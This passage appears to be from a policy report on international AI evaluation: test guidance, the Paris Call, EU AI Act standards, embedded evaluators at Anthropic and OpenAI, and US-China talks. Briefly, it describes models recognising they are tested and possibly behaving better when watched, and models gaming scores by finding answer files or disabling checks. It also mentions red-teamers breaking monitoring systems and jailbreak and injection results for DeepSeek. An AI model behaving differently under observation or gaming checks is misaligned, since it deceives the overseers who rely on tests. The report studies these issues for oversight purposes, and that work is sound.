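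Advice about how to test can also go out of date. In July 2025, the hacking tests limited how much text an agent could process, and doubling that limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words) produced almost no extra successes. UK AISI warned that this might not hold for more capable models. By July 2026, the Network's guidance was referring evaluators to newer UK AISI research in which higher limits raised success rates on hacking tasks. A limit that was high enough for the 2025 models could make a newer model look less capable than it is.

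The most practical remedy is to agree on how to choose a test rather than on one fixed set of questions. The guidance takes this approach, with instructions for evaluators to look for saturation and match the test's difficulty to the models they are comparing. Codex's performance criteria for laboratory methods work similarly.

Changing a test makes it harder to compare new models with old ones. Evaluators can reduce this problem by running the old and new tests on the same models for a while, as long as they start before the best models score near the maximum on the old test.

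The Network also produced its guidance quickly, about seven months after the San Diego meeting, while a major ICH guideline takes years. This was partly because it started from an existing American draft and left out agents, which its members had tested a year earlier.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a rat in a safety study, a language model might recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. In the 2025 exercise, one agent complied with a request to invent an identity and use it to apply for a US social security number, but described the task as an exercise and advised using "such simulations responsibly". Seah and colleagues counted at least two such cases for one agent and five for the other among the English tasks, between 1% and 3% of the total.

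The true rate could be higher, because that count includes only agents that revealed what they had noticed. The test results could also be wrong in either direction. An agent that thinks nothing is real may do something it would refuse to do for an actual user, which makes it look more dangerous than it is. An agent could also behave better because it expects someone to be checking, so the test would make it look safer than it is. Regulators should worry more about the second case, since it could lead them to approve a harmful product.

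Unrealistic tools were one reason agents recognised the simulation. One simulated search tool for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, did not accept the commands that work on the real site. More realistic tools should help, although some agents noticed the simulation without any such clue. The Network's guidance recommends searching transcripts for signs of recognition and reporting any alongside the score. If there are too many transcripts to read, it recommends having another model do the first pass. It also says that measuring recognition a model does not express is still an open research problem. Until someone solves it, a good result on a test of behaviour is weaker evidence than an equally good result in a chemistry laboratory.

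Models can also score well without doing the task, by looking up the answers online, finding a solution file left on the test computer, or switching off the check that would have failed them. This is easier to deal with, because evaluators can cut off internet access where the task doesn't need it, isolate the test computer, and scan the transcripts for cheating.

### Test questions that cannot be published

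Anyone can read the OECD's guideline for a rat study without making the study less useful, but an AI model's benchmark score stops measuring its ability if the model has trained on the questions, even by accident. A model that has memorised the answers to 20% of the questions and can solve half of the rest will score 60%, although its real ability is 50%.

The Network's members released the datasets from the 2025 language exercise on a public website. This lets anyone repeat the work, but later models may have been trained on the questions.

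The usual remedy is to keep the questions private. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme, announced by NIST in July 2026, that tests models on datasets their developers cannot see. It began with models that interpret images, tested on quantum science, genomics and public safety videos. A neutral body holds the questions and scores everyone the same way. Other countries have to trust that body, because they can't inspect the questions either.

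Some test questions are also dangerous to publish. A good test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon contains hints about what that person would need to know. Canada's institute addresses this in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a paper from ISED, the government department responsible for innovation. According to UK AISI's summary, the paper argues for being as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, while withholding sensitive datasets on weapons and hacking and any successful ways to get round a model's safeguards.

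That seems the right division, but it makes the most important tests the hardest to check. Governments could share such material privately. The British and Canadian governments plan to share sensitive reports through channels of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Six of the Network's ten members are outside that alliance, so this could divide the Network into countries that can examine the most sensitive tests and countries that have to take the results on trust.

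### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The governments and companies that signed it committed to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, supported by common technical standards. The full text, in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists misuse for hacking or weapons and loss of human control among the main concerns.

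The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold benchmarking tools and protocols for attacking a model's safeguards. They recognised that the Network could help make results more comparable. Developers promised to disclose known risks and build in ways to shut their models down. They also promised to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". This wording lets companies keep much of their control over who may test their models.

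The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch list a day later added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral.

Only four of the Network's ten members were on the Dutch list: Canada, France, Japan and the UK. Singapore, which ran most of the Network's language tests, was not, although the declaration remained open to new signatures. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that China, Google and Meta had not signed. The United States had not signed either, though its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

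CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the declaration is too weak. Stanciuc points out that it sets no shared limits on risk. It also has no deadline, names no body to write the framework, and provides no penalty for a signatory that does nothing. The criticism about limits is correct, but shared limits may be too much to expect at this stage, given how hard food regulators found it to agree on them. The lack of a responsible body is a more serious weakness. The Network could write the framework, much as ICH's working groups write guidelines, but the declaration doesn't assign it the job, and most of the Network's members had not signed.

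The other main weakness is the absence of the United States and China. On Drezner's account of global rules, a standard that neither supports would have little effect. The reporting format might still spread without the American government's support if enough of the American companies that signed adopted it voluntarily. The signatories can build the promised repository without agreeing on acceptable risk, so whether they do would be an early sign of how serious they are.

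### Britain's plans for the G20

In 2027, the United Kingdom will chair the G20, a group of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that AI would be at the centre of the British presidency. He promised to seek a common set of global principles and standards.

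The plan became more specific on 30 November, when Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact". According to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026), it would call for people to be able to intervene in advanced AI systems, serious incidents to be reported, and safety to be checked independently. Independent checks would need some agreement on what a proper check involves, and the Network's guidance provides only part of that.

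The G20 includes both the United States and China, so an agreement there would carry more weight than the Paris Call but be harder to reach. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. Britain is putting this effort ahead of its own legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so slow progress in the G20 could delay binding British rules.

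## Company influence on AI standards and evaluations

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets binding rules for "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants. Their makers must control risks, train on suitable data and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, but the Act doesn't specify what level is appropriate or how to measure it. Two private organisations that write European product standards, CEN and CENELEC, are working out those details in a joint committee, JTC 21, many of whose members work for companies.

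### How a private standard gains legal force

Harmonized standards under the AI Act are voluntary, but a company that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must assume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A company that takes another route has to prove compliance itself, which is likely to cost more and leave it less certain of the result.

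The European Commission, not CEN or CENELEC, decides whether a standard gets this presumption. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, officials first check that the finished standard accurately reflects the law, then publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The check lets the Commission stop a weak standard, but it comes after years of drafting, when a rejection would leave companies with no standard to follow.

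The European Commission requested the standards on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. It asked for standards on ten subjects, including data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, by the end of April 2025. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the role of the standards bodies, quotes a part of the request about risks to fundamental rights. A laboratory can measure how often recruitment software rejects equally qualified men and women, but engineers have no special authority to decide how large a gap to tolerate.

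JTC 21 started with easier material. In 2024 it approved two documents that were not standards, one on data quality and one on reducing bias, which it based on an existing international text. It finished its standard on quality management, EN 18286, in July 2026, more than 14 months after the original deadline. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, lists 14 October 2026 as the date the standard became applicable. EN 18286 covers how a company organises its design, testing and record-keeping, so it doesn't set a score that a system must reach.

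The Act's main requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. With most of the standards missing, the EU amended the law to postpone the requirements until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and until 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. A slow committee can therefore delay the law, which gives any company that dislikes the law a reason to prolong the drafting.

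The delay has more ordinary explanations. In a newsletter on AI standards, Smith points to the number and complexity of the texts, the standards bodies' limited resources, and a timetable that was tight from the start. JTC 21 is also one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees, and existing international work does not cover some of the Act's requirements. These reasons seem sufficient to explain the delay, and a motive for delay is not evidence that anyone deliberately caused it.

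In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the development of standards. They normally circulate a draft for public comment, revise it and then hold a formal vote. Under the new procedure, a draft that gets enough support at the comment stage skips the formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure, and says the committee will deal with the comments in the next version of the standard.

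The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that anyone in a member country can comment on a draft standard, even without belonging to a national standards body, but it also reports strict new time limits for resolving comments. These limits probably disadvantage outsiders more than companies. The comment stage is the main chance for a union or charity with nobody on the committee to change the text, while a company whose engineers helped write the draft has already influenced it.

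### Who sits on JTC 21

In January 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory published a count of the committee's members. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025) reports that 55% of the 143 members, or about 79 people, came from companies or consultancies. Other news reports of the study put academics at 16% and civil society groups at 9%. By comparison, industry supplied about 43% of the participants in the Codex nutrition committee.

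Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) describes the standards bodies as heavily skewed towards the technology industry and accuses companies of writing the rules for their own products behind closed doors. Its count of industry participants is hard to check because, as the group complained to the Commission, JTC 21 publishes neither minutes nor a list of participants. The count also groups consultants with companies, which raises the total, although some consultants may work mainly for public bodies. It doesn't show who drafted which text.

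In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission defended the process, saying that transparency is a principle of international standard-setting and part of a code of conduct that CEN-CENELEC reminds participants of at the start of each meeting. CEN-CENELEC similarly argued in its October update that the public comment stage ensures transparency and inclusiveness.

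Neither answer addresses the complaint about the missing list. A code of conduct may improve participants' behaviour, but it doesn't show outsiders who took part. ICH has published the membership of its working groups since 2017, so the request is not extreme. Corporate Europe Observatory has since complained to the Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures that the standards bodies work transparently, inclusively and accountably.

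Some critics want to take the most political standards away from the committee. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes a proposal by the researchers Yeung and Shaw, who cite JTC 21 as a good example of the problem. For digital products that attract serious political disagreement, they want the Commission to preside over the work and issue "common specifications" instead, which the AI Act already allows as a fallback. The Commission, which answers to an elected parliament, would then be responsible for choosing thresholds, but it would still need technical advice, much of it from the same companies.

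### A faster code for general-purpose models

JTC 21's standards are for high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the EU used a Code of Practice, which took much less time to write. The Commission appointed independent experts to chair the drafting, and nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and governments took part. Work began in September 2024. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March, and the final text appeared in July 2025, about two months late.

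Developers commented on drafts of the code like everyone else, but they also had separate workshops with the chairs. The first draft required companies to assess large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The third draft, in a change that suited developers, moved it to a list of additional risks for companies to consider. The final code requires companies to assess four risks in every case: loss of human control, harmful manipulation, hacking, and help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

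This change looks like a win for industry, and it may be one, but there is also a reasonable case for it on the merits. The Act defines systemic risk by the scale of possible harm, and biased decisions usually depend on how a particular employer or bank uses a model. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, calling the change capture would require evidence that pressure from companies caused it, and the sequence of drafts shows only that the text moved in the direction they preferred.

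The code sets procedures but lets each company that signs define its own levels of risk and decide which are acceptable. Before releasing one of the most advanced models, a signatory must bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it makes the requirement depend on how hard a company looks.

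More than 20 companies had signed the code by August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the law and show in some other way that it complies.

### Access by law and by invitation

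Since August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code. It can do so when a company's documents aren't enough to show whether it is complying, or to investigate systemic risks. The AI Office can appoint independent experts to do the testing. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

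Some developers voluntarily give outsiders access, and in 2026 those arrangements became much closer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stresses that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, although it can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

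OpenAI followed a month later with narrower agreements. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each working on an agreed subject. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models undermine their own alignment training or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI runs for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

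| | AI Office | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | EU law | Company's commitment | Agreement with each assessor |
| Extent | What an investigation needs | Similar to an employee's | Agreed subject, for weeks or months |
| Company's power over publication | No veto, but the law protects trade secrets | No veto; can require redactions | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
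| If the company withdraws access | Risk of a fine | Public criticism | Public criticism, possibly a contract dispute |

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of this pledge. OpenAI instead presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's pledge.

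Apollo Research had argued for wider access in September. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have usually tested a model just before its public release, when the company's own staff may already have been using it for months. An outsider who sees only the finished model also can't check whether the company's monitoring covers every internal use. Apollo benefits if companies accept this argument, since it markets itself as an embedded evaluator, but the argument is sound because some of an AI model's risks depend on how the developer handles it. Pesticide testing is different in this respect, since a laboratory can learn most of what it needs from a sample.

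### What withheld evidence does to a conclusion

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, assesses the dangers from the company's own models. Its section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. This conclusion rests on eight claims, including that the models were very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that the company had not noticed. The report also includes a review of this assessment by Claude, but a review by the company's own model is no substitute for an outside opinion.

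In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of that section after reading the internal version. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

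Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report, and these led METR's reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public version could therefore agree with METR that the risk was low, but rely on safeguards that METR trusted less. This difference will matter more with each new model, because as models become more capable, their limited ability will no longer be a reason to think the risk is low.

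The review was fairly brief and predated METR's employee-like access, so the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report and could not check it against the underlying records. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic's feedback led to small changes in wording and method but did not change their conclusions.

If companies can block evaluators' reports and nobody knows how often they do, even the reports they allow can mislead the public. Suppose evaluators find serious faults in six of 20 reviews, and companies block three of those six. Readers see 17 reviews, three of them critical, and conclude that about 18% of reviews found serious faults, when the true figure is 30%. A rule that evaluators may always disclose that a report was blocked or redacted removes most of this error.

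METR had such a right in its next and larger project, which studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it included a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

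Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises an 11-week study in which METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people held some 15 interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them. One benchmark index gave 1.9 times, but other reasonable ways of analysing it gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Readers who have only the public figures can't narrow that range much, so they have to decide how far to trust METR's reading of the evidence that isn't public.

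*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic reported a considerable speed-up from AI but said that its research was not yet going twice as fast. The redactions hid a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

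The public wording wasn't false, but it left out the doubt about whether Anthropic had crossed its early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. The second point would have been harder for METR to make without access to the private version.

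Outsiders can't easily assess Anthropic's reason for the redactions. Helping rivals build powerful models faster could be dangerous, and it would also hurt Anthropic's business. Only someone who has read the deleted passage can judge which of these concerns better explains the deletion.

### Other ways to influence a test

Companies influence AI standards and evaluations most visibly through committee seats and control over access. They can also shape a test through the data they supply, the money they give, the people they know, and the way they prepare a model for it.

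Company data can be unreliable, as a survey at Anthropic shows. In its February 2026 risk report, the company argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) found the sample too small and the questions too coarse to support much of a conclusion. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative. METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the risk because of later evidence, including its own tests. The miscounted answer was probably a mistake, and METR found it only because it could see how the company had reached its totals.

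The best-known case involving money is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI paid the research group Epoch AI to create it and received most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored far higher on the test than any earlier model. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known who was paying. OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the material, but outsiders had no evidence of this beyond the two organisations' statements.

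METR took no payment from Anthropic for the research study, though it did accept free use of the company's models, mostly for data analysis. METR's *Updates* records commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably manage financially without a developer's goodwill. But it also depends on developers for access, and an evaluator known for its inside access would lose much of its value if they stopped inviting it.

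Personal ties are harder to measure. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

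Gyges is right about the evaluators' authority. Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks, but a bank can't ask those examiners to leave. The objection about social ties is weaker as a prediction of what METR would publish, because METR has since publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence and disclosed its redactions. An evaluator with friends at a company might still have been harsher without those friendships, and no record could rule that out.

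A company can prepare a model specially for a test, as Meta did in April 2025. Meta announced that its new Llama 4 Maverick had taken second place on LMArena, which ranks models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers. But Meta had entered an experimental version, tuned for conversation, that differed from the one it released. Its announcement mentioned the experimental version, but LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer and changed its own rules in response. The released version later ranked 32nd. A regulator who relied on the original ranking would have been judging a model that was not available to the public.

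### Whether anyone can write a test without the developers

Developers have a strong argument for a large role in AI standards and evaluations. They know how best to elicit their own models' abilities, which versions exist, and where earlier tests went wrong, so outsiders working alone may underestimate a model. Evaluators also depend on developers for any testing before release. Excluding companies would probably produce worse tests.

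This is a good argument for making companies answer questions and share data, but not for letting them choose the test, set the threshold or edit the result. ICH separated those roles in its study of rat cancer tests, in which companies supplied the cases and regulators judged them without industry members present. METR's work is similar, except that the company decides how much METR can see and publish.

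Outsiders can also find faults that developers have missed. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Later that year, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI, also for three weeks and with similar results. The researchers needed the companies' permission to begin but could design the attacks without their help.

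Expertise limits what government evaluators can do in practice. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, argued that evaluators' skill and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported. Two and a half people can review a company's argument, but they can't repeat most of its experiments. To rely less on developers, governments will have to pay for more evaluators who can repeat those experiments.

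### What each safeguard blocks

The safeguards on offer deal with different channels, so adopting one can leave the others open.

| Safeguard | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing committee members and drafts | Hidden influence through committee seats | A majority that argues openly for its own interests |
| Commission writes the specification | Company control of the drafting | Dependence on companies' data and advice |
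| Legal right of access | Refusing or ending an inspection | Selective or mistaken data |
| Right to disclose redactions | Removing findings without anyone knowing | The public still can't check the evidence |
| Funding from other sources | Pressure through fees | Friendships, and hopes of a job at the company |
| Conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods | Quick moves between evaluator and developer | Looser social ties |
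| Secret questions, and tests of the released version | Training on the answers and special test versions | General practice on similar tasks |

Several of these measures are easy to adopt. JTC 21 could publish a list of its members immediately. OpenAI's protocols already provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work there. A legal right of access is harder because a legislature must grant it and the agency using it needs staff who know what to ask for.

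The EU has the legal power to demand access to AI models but may struggle to find enough experts to evaluate them. METR and the other embedded evaluators have the expertise, but they need an invitation from the developer. The AI Act could combine legal power with outside expertise, since it lets the AI Office appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. A developer that refused them access would risk a fine. The Commission would still have to decide how much of their evidence to publish.

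## The United States and China on AI testing

The EU can demand access to general-purpose models sold in Europe, but American and Chinese companies build most of the advanced ones. Neither the American nor the Chinese government was among the first signatories of the Paris Call, and China does not belong to the Network. But the two governments discussed AI with each other for much of 2026, and in November the American side said it expected to exchange methods for testing models before release.

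### The American position

In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI and gave it a new mandate. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes CAISI's job as writing guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and helping industry develop voluntary standards. In its announcement, the Commerce Department also told CAISI to assess the AI systems of America's adversaries, guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and help secure American dominance of international AI standards.

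According to NIST, one aim of CAISI's work in the Network is to "counter authoritarian influence". China seems unlikely to join on those terms.

CAISI is a scientific body that also works for the United States, one of the competitors. Its evaluation of DeepSeek, published in September 2025, reflects both roles. CAISI downloaded three of the Chinese company's models, ran them on its own computers and compared them with four American models. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. When testers used a common trick for getting around safety rules, that model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

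These findings are useful to anyone considering building on DeepSeek's models. Because the company publishes its models' weights, the files needed to run them, a Chinese laboratory could repeat the tests and dispute the results. Nobody outside the American government can repeat the tests it has since designed for American models.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It called for a voluntary framework to test whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House finished the framework by the August deadline, weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies.

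According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the order has a small group of national security officials build a classified benchmark of hacking ability. A model that reaches a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks its developer for up to 30 days' access before the developer first releases it to "trusted partners", which include companies that run critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

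The White House had not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026), and does not appear to have released it since. The order gives no public definition of a covered model and no criteria for choosing the trusted partners.

Some of this secrecy is justified, because publishing the exercises would spoil the test and could help criminals. But without revealing any exercises, the government could publish how many there are, how many attempts and which tools it allows, and whether it tests versions of models with their safety training removed.

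Without those details, other countries cannot compare their results with the American ones. If two governments reached opposite verdicts on a model, an outsider could not tell whether they had used different exercises, thresholds or model versions.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department bring in research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory to check the government's evaluation standards. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from developers. Their review should catch mistakes, and it would separate writing the standard from checking it. It would do little to help other countries compare results, because a foreign government would have to trust the American research centre instead of the NSA.

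### China's standards and testing bodies

China's main compulsory test concerns the content of a model's answers. Since August 2023, companies whose public generative AI services can influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published detailed requirements in February 2024, and a national standard based on them took effect in November 2025.

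The 2024 document lists 31 risks, including incitement against the state, ethnic discrimination and theft of trade secrets. A company must build a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all of them. The tester draws at least 1,000 at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. In separate checks, the model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones.

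This standard combines a test procedure with a threshold, which the Network has never attempted. The threshold is fairly loose, though. If the 1,000 questions were spread evenly over the 31 risks, each risk would get about 32, so a service could fail every question on three risks and still score just over 90%.

Much of the standard could never be common to both countries. CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation also counted how often models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives that CAISI considered inaccurate or misleading. The Chinese standard treats answers that undermine national unity or "core socialist values" as failures. An answer about Taiwan's political status could therefore pass one country's test for the same reason it fails the other's.

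Newer Chinese documents cover hazards that also worry American officials. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from September 2025, lists misuse for cyberattacks, access to knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of human control. The framework is guidance and does not specify a test for any of these hazards.

China's counterpart to the government institutes in the Network is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. It is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, rather than a single government testing centre. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks alongside the United States in November 2023, but was not a founding member of the Network, which formed a year later. It isn't clear whether China ever asked to join.

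The United States and China work together on formal standards. Both belong to the joint AI committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. The committee has an American secretariat and held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018. In 2024 China adopted the committee's standard on AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, as a national standard. Much like the EU's EN 18286, it covers how an organisation manages its AI work. American and Chinese companies could therefore both follow it without running any of the same tests.

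China also wants a new international forum. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. A government action plan published at the same time called for a system to test and evaluate AI risks and for countries to share information about threats. If each power promotes its own tests in the forum it prefers, they could end up with what Drezner calls rival standards.

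### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Treasury Secretary Bessent said the two delegations were discussing AI guardrails and would set up a protocol on best practices to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He also called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead. An AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai described the visit more modestly, writing that it had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue (Fudan University, 2026).

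Bessent made the next, more specific proposal in New York on 20 September, when he suggested to Chinese officials that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, describes these as incidents that threaten national security. The Americans left chip export restrictions out of the proposal, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

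Two days later, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports. When President Xi Jinping visited the White House that week, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted restrictions, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

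The visit still produced an agreement. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that both governments' statements promised a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with a session in November. The news report *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical. They differ mainly in that the American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House had said both sides agreed to use the new term. The discrepancy is trivial in itself, but it is a good reason to be careful with agreements that only one government has described.

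Berkowitz notes that the incident channel also lacked a stated threshold for which incidents were serious enough to report. By 17 November the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Testing became an explicit part of the talks on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, in a speech in New York, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release. He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Six days later the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

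Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). That day, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*). Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*).

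Trump then told the American broadcaster NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He said they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

The next day Bessent announced an understanding on military AI. In an interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that no major operation should begin without a human. A missile defence system that fires by itself would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work. By contrast, both governments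 had publicly confirmed a narrower understanding in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
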